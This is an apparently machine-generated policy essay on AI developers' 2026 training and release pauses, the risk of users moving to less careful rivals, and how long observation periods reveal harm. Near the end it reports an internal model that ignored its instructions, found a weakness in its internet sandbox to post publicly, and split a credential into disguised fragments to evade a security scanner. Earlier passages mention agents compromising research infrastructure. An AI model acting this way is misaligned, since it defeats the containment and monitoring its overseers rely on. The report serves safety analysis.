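### Where the computing power went

Pausing the training of one model need not slow the whole company, because researchers can use the same computers for other work. This reportedly happened at OpenAI, and the company's own figures largely confirm it, although the figures cover the restrictions that followed on 7 August, not the two-week pause.

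OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows that the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the shutdown. Much of Astra's remaining share of that computing went to runs that tested the new security measures. The restrictions seem to have reduced training at this stage.

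The 7 August restrictions applied only to Astra-class models, which then had to run in more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages also allow a rough estimate of the change in total computing power. If Astra-class models used *A* units before the restrictions and other models used *B*, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and the total fell by only about 2%.

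The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. They don't show how useful the other work was, and a researcher who moves to a weaker model may make less progress with the same hardware. But they are a good reason to ask whether a developer that announces a pause is stopping work or moving it elsewhere.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

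OpenAI stopped training again the same month because of another incident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company later said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

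OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, in the middle of this pause. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a week earlier, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for what it lost during the 11 days, though Lotz notes that both it and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Again, OpenAI had found the problem before it paused, and it used the time to repair its containment.

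### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said the delay was not a response to any incident. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

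Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model, which several headlines described as a delayed release. The model didn't exist yet, and Anthropic's current models remain on sale, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and can still improve and release models it has already pretrained. The delay will probably push back the next generation's release, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

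*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, but for the whole industry rather than OpenAI alone.

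One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought this was unlikely to stay secret, because employees would know and could speak up. The doubt is fair, because outsiders can't compare the January start with when Anthropic would otherwise have begun.

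Moving staff could slow Anthropic for longer than six weeks, because a company can restart a training run in a day but takes longer to rebuild a team. Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the earlier moves are indefinite.

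Anthropic's share price rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. Investors may have approved of the caution, but they may also have been reacting to weekend rumours in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, though on 5 December it and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The shares had also been trading for only 11 days, and large swings are common that early.

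Even if the announcement caused the rise, the rise would not show that investors reward slower releases. Anthropic had not withdrawn a product or told customers to wait for one. Delaying a finished model would put revenue at risk immediately, so investors might react differently.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more advanced than any before it, its researchers will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop stronger ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. The rule doesn't delay general release or prevent staff from using the model for other work.

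The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait trivial. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic because there may be fewer than six generations left and researchers may make progress during the waits.

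The second possibility is a serious weakness. Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model to develop the next one, just as OpenAI's researchers moved their computing power to models other than Astra. Each wait could therefore set Anthropic back by much less than 14 days.

Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a "first small step", and he wants the law to make every developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Starting small is defensible, because a short trial could show whether staff can follow such a rule and how much it slows their research. But it will answer Häggström's criticism only if Anthropic publishes the results and then lengthens the wait.

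Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues the opposite. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. This argument depends on the difference between two invented numbers, and a company would obviously be tempted to overestimate how much safer it is than its competitors.

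In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Critics reply that these sacrifices are far too small for the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the new steps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No developer has held back on its own for nearly that long.

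### How long developers have waited

Developers held back finished models for between four months and almost two years. The completed pauses in training were much shorter, at 11 days and two weeks. But OpenAI paused its largest run for longer, and Anthropic's current delay will last at least six weeks.

No developer based the length of its delay on how long a harm would take to detect. That would have meant estimating the time for a particular harm, then waiting at least that long while people used the model. OpenAI came closest with GPT-2, because it released weaker versions and looked for misuse before releasing stronger ones, but it did not first estimate how long misuse would take to detect. Google and Anthropic released their early chatbots after rivals had done so, and the delays of 2026 depended mainly on how long it took to build safeguards or secure the company's own systems.

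Google held back LaMDA for almost two years, the only delay longer than the 17 months between GPT-4o's release and OpenAI's new rules on delusion and emotional reliance. Very few people could use LaMDA in that time, so even a delay that long could reveal little about harm from prolonged use.

| Case | What the developer delayed | Length | What rivals did meanwhile | Known cost | What the time revealed |
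|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | General release of the full model | 264 days | Two students published a copy | Little revenue; accusations of hype | Potential for misuse, but no strong evidence of it |
| Google's LaMDA, 2021–23 | General release of a chatbot | Almost 2 years | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Head start and key staff | An engineer's belief that it was sentient |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022–23 | Access for customers | About a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT | The chance to be first | Research findings, but nothing about public use |
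| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–23 | General release | About 7 months, including 6 of safety work | None sold a comparable model | Probably small | Faults in expert tests, and others in Bing |
| Anthropic's Mythos class, 2026 | General release | About 4 months | OpenAI and Google released new models | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's account | Hacking ability; the jailbreak surfaced after release |
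| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic and Google released new models | "Great cost", with no total figure | Astra's possible hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | No figure | No new harm reported |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | Possibly weeks of its lead | Too early to tell |
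| Anthropic's new rule, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits | Unknown | Too early to tell |

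## Do users move to less careful developers?

When a careful developer delays a release, some of its customers will want a better model than the one it offers and will buy one from a rival. If that rival tests less and responds more slowly when something goes wrong, the delay has moved those customers to a more dangerous product. The rival can also spend the revenue from them on its next model, and some of them will never come back. If this argument is right, delays by the most careful developers do the most damage, because their customers give up the most safety when they switch.

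This displacement claim could be true, but it depends on how many users leave and how harmful each model is.

### When waiting backfires

Let *h* be the average harm that one person's use of a model causes in a month. If the developer releases its new model at once, each user suffers h_new. If it waits, a fraction *d* of users go to a rival and suffer h_rival, while the rest keep the old model and suffer h_old. Average harm during the delay is then (1 − *d*) × h_old + *d* × h_rival. When the old model is the least harmful of the three, this is lower than h_new if

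*d* < (h_new − h_old) / (h_rival − h_old).

Suppose each user's monthly harm is 1 unit with the old model (h_old), 2 with the new model (h_new) and 5 with the rival's model (h_rival). The break-even diversion share is 25%, meaning that waiting causes as much harm as releasing immediately if 25% of users switch to the rival. With 100 users, an immediate release causes 200 units of harm a month. If the developer waits, the total is 140 if 10 users switch and 260 if 40 do.

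The diversion share has to include people who never used the developer's old model. Someone who would have joined for the new model but picks a rival during the delay is exposed to any harm from the rival's model, just like a customer who leaves.

By the same formula, a delay can raise harm only if the rival's model is more harmful than the new model, not just the old one. If h_rival were 2 in the example, the same as h_new, the break-even share would be 100%, and the delay could not raise harm even if almost everyone left.

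A delay also has effects after it ends. Suppose it lasts *T* months and the new model then stays in use for *M* months. During the delay the developer fixes faults that would have caused *f* units of harm per user-month, and a share *s* of the users who left stay away throughout the *M* months. The break-even diversion share becomes

*d* = [*T*(h_new − h_old) + *Mf*] / [*T*(h_rival − h_old) + *Ms*(h_rival − h_new + *f*)].

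With a three-month delay followed by six months of use, the example gives these break-even shares:

| | Everyone who left returns | Half of them stay away |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes nothing | 25% | 14% |
| It removes a quarter of the new model's harm | 50% | 27% |

Fixing faults raises the share of users a developer can lose before waiting stops being worthwhile, and lasting losses lower it. In this example the two effects roughly cancel out. The bottom row may overstate the benefit of waiting, because it assumes the developer would not have fixed the same faults soon after an ordinary release. If the developer would have caught them within a few weeks, the benefit is much smaller.

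All of this concerns delays to general release. A pause in training or internal use gives customers no reason to leave unless it also delays the next release.

### How readily customers switch

The best evidence on whether users move to other AI developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. Its customers can switch models easily, so if users anywhere leave an AI developer that falls behind, they should do so there.

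*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, customers adopted it quickly as use of the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell. Use of leading models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also grew fast without visibly taking usage from comparable models. Fradkin interprets this to mean that some releases mainly replace the same company's older model, while others bring in new usage.

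*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to December 2025 and found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7. It also studied Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that xAI released in late August. xAI subsidised its price and made it free in a popular coding app. Within a week it had a huge share of the market, but use of the other top models continued on its earlier trend.

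These studies measure what happens when a company releases a model, whereas the displacement claim is about a company that holds back. But at each release, rivals' customers could have switched to the new model, and most didn't in the 20 days after launch. Fradkin gives an example of a company that kept its customers although its model was neither the cheapest nor the best on tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (small chunks of text), against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one programming test, it scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode, while Gemini scored 72.9%. Customers still used Claude more, though Google limited use of Gemini's early version, which probably slowed its growth.

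MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes a workshop where economists were surprised that older models often kept their users on a platform that makes switching easy. The post suggests that trying a new model may cost more than it seems, that customers may have built their software around a particular model, or that the models may be good at different things. Any of these would help a developer keep its users if it delayed a release by a few weeks.

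However, existing customers are only part of the diversion share. Usage on OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in the first three months of Fradkin's data. In a market growing that fast, a developer can keep all its customers and still lose most of the new usage to rivals. The studies are less reassuring here, because we can't tell from them how much of a rival's growth would have gone to a developer that was holding back.

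The leading developer also changes over longer periods. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50% early in the year. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. A 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again describes frequent turnover among the leading models and companies.

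A developer could probably delay a release by a few weeks and lose few existing customers, but one that released nothing for a year would almost certainly lose many. Harms that appear slowly call for long delays, so the diversion share is likely to be highest where waiting would otherwise be most useful.

### Using several models is not the same as switching

Many customers have more than one supplier, so it is easy to overstate how often they switch. Fradkin found that popular apps for programming and for chatting with invented characters all used a mix of models. But an app has many users, and each may use only one model.

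Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms' use of models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In any month, over half of the firms used a single model. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still concentrated more than 90% of their usage on one model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. Most of the widely used models on Azure in that period were OpenAI's, so a firm with several models might still have had only one supplier.

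A firm that already has a second supplier can move its work quickly if the first falls behind. Diversion shares may therefore rise in the future as more firms use several models, but this growth is not evidence that firms are switching now.

A bigger weakness is that all these figures leave out most people. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), and its customers mostly use it for programming or role-play. It has no data on people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' own apps, who are the most exposed to harm from prolonged use. They may be less likely to leave than a programmer, because their past conversations are in one app and many of them don't follow model releases. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by releasing a model later in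 some countries than in others and comparing how many customers it loses in each group.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

When a government blocks a product, that can also test whether users move to other developers. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and people in Italy regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that many Italians tried to get around the country's ban on ChatGPT. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose on the first working day of the ban. They estimate that Google's index of these searches, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher that day than it would have been without the ban. Over that week, use of harder-to-block connections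 to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

They also reported that Italian programmers were about half as likely as usual to publish new software in the first two business days. That result hasn't held up well. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version of the work with over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work. Less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones resolved fewer routine problems.

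People often cite the ban as evidence of what users do when they lose an AI product, but it is weak evidence about the diversion share. Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure how many people moved to a rival. They note that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but both companies were still limiting who could sign up, so most people had few alternatives. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

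Italians could also use VPNs to get around the ban on ChatGPT, but a VPN doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. Their use of VPNs does suggest that many people were attached to ChatGPT in particular, which should make them slower to leave when OpenAI only delays an upgrade.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was more like a delay. For 19 days, Anthropic's customers could not use its newest general model but could still use the previous one, Opus 4.8. If Anthropic published usage figures for those days, outsiders could estimate how many customers left and how many returned in July.

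### What happened to adult websites

Researchers have measured how users switch between companies more precisely in another online market, pornography, where some companies followed a rule and others ignored it. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked access in nearly all of these states instead of checking ages. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, stayed open without checking.

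Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, including visits through VPNs, which other studies miss. Half of the time people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites was already on sites that ignored the laws. Of the time they had spent on sites that complied, 59% continued through VPNs, about 21% moved to sites that ignored the laws, and about 21% stopped. The records exclude private browsing, where much of this activity takes place, and the panel contained only adults.

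Search data show a similar pattern. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that three months after the laws, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the main site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said in a statement quoted by the digital-rights group EFF that its traffic in Louisiana had dropped by about 80% after it complied with the law there, and warned that users would go to sites that didn't comply. Aylo was arguing against these laws, so it had a reason to stress its losses. A company that counts visitors by their apparent location will also count someone in Louisiana with a VPN as a visitor from somewhere else. Time spent on Pornhub across the affected states fell by 54% in the data from Brown and colleagues, which avoid this problem.

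These laws restricted access, while a developer that delays a release only withholds an improvement. Pornhub's earlier decision to tighten its own standards while staying open is therefore a closer comparison. In 2020 it removed every video from unverified users, about 80% of its library. *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 55% at less regulated fringe sites and by 10% at its mainstream competitors.

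This is the best evidence for the displacement claim, since a market leader became more careful on its own and less careful sites grew fastest. But the percentages don't show that most of the lost visitors went to fringe sites, because a small site that grows by 55% can gain fewer visits than a large site that grows by 10%.

Two differences suggest that the diversion share would be lower for AI than for Pornhub. A developer that delays a release takes nothing away from its users, so fewer of them have a reason to leave than when Pornhub removed most of what it offered. Adult sites are also free and nearly interchangeable, while an AI customer may have a paid subscription or software built around one model.

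Two other differences suggest that AI users would be more likely to move. Many visitors to Pornhub could keep using it through a VPN, but AI customers who want a better model have to get it from another developer. If the VPN users had instead moved or stopped in the same proportions as other visitors, about half the time spent on sites that complied would have moved to sites that didn't. AI models also improve much faster than adult websites, so a developer's old model becomes less attractive with each month the developer delays a new one.

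### How careful the rivals are

If users do leave, the harm depends on where they go. The widest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall grade, its score out of 4.3, and its grade for "current harms".

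| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades give the displacement claim some support if Anthropic is the company that waits, since all its rivals score lower. But the nearest two are not far behind, and customers who leave for a better model are likely to choose a company with models of similar quality, which in 2026 usually means OpenAI or Google.

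This greatly affects the formula's result. Suppose 80% of the users who leave go to a rival whose model is no worse than the delayed one, with a harm of 2, and the other 20% go to one with a harm of 5. The average harm for users who leave is then 2.6 instead of 5, and the break-even diversion share rises from 25% to 62.5%.

Customers who mainly want a low price may choose differently. Grok Code Fast 1 came from xAI, which got an F, and became popular partly because it was free. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost roughly 90% less than comparable closed ones. If an open model turns out to be harmful, its developer can't withdraw the copies other companies are running, so a quick reversal like OpenAI's in April 2025 wouldn't work.

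When a careless company is the one waiting, the displacement claim supports waiting. If xAI delayed a model that was more harmful than its current one, customers who stayed would suffer less harm, and so would any who left for a safer rival. At most a few developers can therefore use the claim to justify not waiting, and each would have to show that its products are safer than the ones its customers would choose instead.

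The index can't settle that. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency. A company can lose marks for a weak whistleblowing policy without harming any users. The indicators also include whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence and whether it took part in the institute's own survey.

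The grades for current harms are more relevant, but they combine results on safety benchmarks with watermarking, user privacy and military use. The experts chose their own weights for the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute published only the average of their grades. Readers can't tell from a B- and a C whether one company's models cause 10% or 50% less harm per user than another's.

Counting known cases of harm doesn't solve the problem either. The institute notes that families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against leading companies, including OpenAI and Google. A company with hundreds of millions of users will face more claims than a small one, even if its product is safer. To compare harm per user-month, researchers would need to know how many people use each product and for how long, and would have to look equally hard for harm at every company.

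The evidence so far suggests that a delay of a few weeks by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google probably wouldn't move enough people to much worse products to cancel out its benefits, as long as the delayed model was riskier than the old one. A year-long delay might move that many.

### When the new model is safer

So far we have assumed that the new model is more harmful than the old one. If it is less harmful, delaying its release raises harm even when no users leave, because everyone keeps using the more harmful old model.

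Suppose a developer tests whether its models use passwords or files without permission. The current model does so in 40% of scenarios and the new one in 4%. During a delay, users who stay with the developer have to keep using the model that does this ten times as often.

Newer models are not safer on every measure, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes pre-release tests, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when a customer instructed it to assert something it knew to be false.

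Tests like these also cover only the harms a developer already knows to look for. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update as an improvement, but it made the model sycophantic. A new model can beat the old one on every test and still cause a harm nobody has thought to measure, whereas people have had months to discover the old model's faults.

A developer then has to weigh a known improvement against an unknown risk. Suppose the old model causes 2 units of harm per user-month and the new one causes 1. A three-month delay exposes each user to 3 extra units of harm, even if nobody leaves. To outweigh that over the following six months, the developer would have to use the delay to remove more than half of the new model's remaining harm. That would be difficult in three months, unless the developer has reason to suspect a serious fault.

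A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by adding the improvement to the model people already use, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in October 2025.

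## Would a longer observation period find more harm?

A developer that delays a release can learn from the delay only by watching people or models that could reveal something new. What it learns depends on how many people it watches and for how long. A popular chatbot has enough users to watch almost immediately, so time is usually the main limit.

### Exposure and latency

Suppose a model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. If a developer watches *n* users, its chance of seeing no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000, so the developer has to watch that many users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For any rare harm, dividing 3 by its frequency gives approximately the number of users needed.

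This assumes that the developer recognises every case. If it recognises only 1 in 100, it needs about 3 million users. A single case also rarely proves that the model caused harm, because some people have a mental health crisis whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose 10 people in 10,000 would have one anyway, and the model raises that to 11. The developer would have to compare about 1.6 million users with as many similar people who did not use the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

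A harm that takes six months to develop can't appear in a 30-day trial, however many people take part. Watching 180,000 people for one month produces as many months of use as watching 30,000 people for six, but the one-month trial would find no cases of that harm. People also drop out during a longer trial. If 10% of the remaining users leave each month, only 53% are left after six months, so the developer would have to start with about 56,000 people to still have 30,000 at the end.

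For a product as popular as ChatGPT, a longer release interval therefore adds little useful exposure. The extra time helps reveal a slow harm only if people use the same model long enough for the harm to develop. If OpenAI doubled its interval from 49 days to 98, users who always move to the newest model would still spend less than six months on each one.

### What testers and users can find

Software can simulate 30,000 conversations overnight, so testing before release can catch even a rare bad reply if the simulated conversations resemble real ones. With more time, testers can design tests for a particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong. OpenAI's testers reportedly found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. But because a simulated user can't become isolated, testers can find out whether a model encourages emotional reliance but not what happens to someone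 who talks to it every night for half a year.

A limited release involves real users, but often too few to reveal rare harms. With 5,000 users, a developer has at least a 95% chance of seeing a case only if the harm affects at least 1 person in about 1,700. The users it selects may also differ from its ordinary customers, as they did with Mythos.

| Harm | Testing before release | Limited release or internal use | Longer interval after general release |
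|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies that many users would notice | Finds them if testers look | Usually finds them | Adds little, because users notice within days |
| Unwanted actions during long tasks | Misses many if the tests are short | Finds them with close monitoring | Finds them in kinds of work that selected users don't do |
| Harm that builds up over months of use | Finds warning signs in the replies | Finds it only if enough typical users stay for months | Finds it if people keep the same model long enough |
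| Damage during training or testing | Comes too late if testers start just before release | Comes too late for damage already done | Does not help |

Internal use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the barriers meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its work publicly.

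On another task, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when needed, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. A monitor that checked each action separately could easily have missed this.

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

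The episode is good evidence that monitoring a model in use reveals failures that existing tests miss. It is weaker evidence for long observation periods, because OpenAI does not report how many days of use it took to find the failures. The company found them by giving the model long tasks and monitoring those tasks, and it would have found very little by waiting without doing either.

### What happened with medicines

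Medicine has a much longer record of products that passed their tests and later proved harmful. Most of the main trials behind American drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. A trial of 1,000 people has less than a 10% chance of including a single case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and a six-month trial can't detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

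*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, it found 123 events affecting 71 of the medicines, or 32%. Only three of the events were withdrawals. For the affected medicines, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

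Even four years would miss a lot of harm. An earlier study cited in the review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

Other research examines whether hurried decisions let more harm through. Under a 1992 law, the FDA agreed to decide on most drug applications by fixed deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives their corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

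Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the result noticeably. The original figures were 14% and 3%. After the FDA challenged the data, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said that many more were missing from the agency's own records.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison over a longer period. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs again had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because staff had too little time at the end to settle warning labels and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out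 obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with worrying trial results might both take longer to review and cause more harm later. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but the objection is reasonable.

Downing and colleagues' results partly support Carpenter's. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that medicines approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other medicines. But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. If longer reviews always found more harm, those medicines should have done worse. The FDA probably finishes quickly when the evidence is clear. These studies therefore support waiting until the tests are finished to set a launch date more than they support adding days to every review.

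Many drug harms appear only after approval, even when testers have been careful, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. The 4.2-year figure is a poor guide to how long AI harms take to appear, because a new drug may take years to reach enough patients, while a chatbot can reach millions of people in a day. Developers can also read or scan conversations, whereas a drug company has to wait for doctors and patients to report problems.

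In other ways, AI is harder to study than a drug. A drug stays the same for decades, while OpenAI would release about 31 new version numbers in 4.2 years at its current median interval. Prescriptions also record who took a drug. Drug trials usually include a comparison group, which a company lacks if it moves all its users to a new model at once.

### Whether small, frequent releases teach more

The best-known argument against long waits is OpenAI's case for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and on that view it made sense to treat GPT-2 with great caution. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from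 the current one. It also thinks each release gives society time to adapt.

This is partly right, because if a developer keeps training while it waits, a longer release interval produces a bigger jump. A developer that releases annually instead of quarterly ships twelve months of progress at once rather than about three. After a big jump, developers have more trouble working out which change caused a fault, and users have had no practice with a milder version.

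The argument is much weaker for slow harms, which frequent releases make harder to trace. Someone who always uses OpenAI's newest numbered model will use four or five different ones over six months.

GPT-2's staged release showed that small steps don't require short intervals either. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He also thought the post favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune reported in March 2025. That burden of proof would be especially hard to meet for a harm that takes months to develop.

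MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, makes a more basic objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards. The objection is strong for irreversible disasters, but it does not apply to most chatbot faults, which a company can correct.

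Even when a fault can be corrected, it matters how the developer responds to finding it. Mowshowitz thinks iteration can work if it leads a company to the underlying problem, but is dangerous if the company only patches one symptom after another. The return of sycophancy in 2026 suggests that a quick repair can leave the cause in place.

A developer could release models often and still observe some of them for a long time by keeping older models in service. If it released a model every 49 days, keeping each one for a year would mean running seven or eight at a time. That would be expensive, but it could instead keep one model in four for a full year, which would give researchers a group of long-term users to study.

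### The gap between internal and public models

A developer can use a model internally while delaying its release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems, and will do so internally. If a developer adds 60 days before general release but keeps training and using new models internally, the gap between staff access and public access grows by 60 days.

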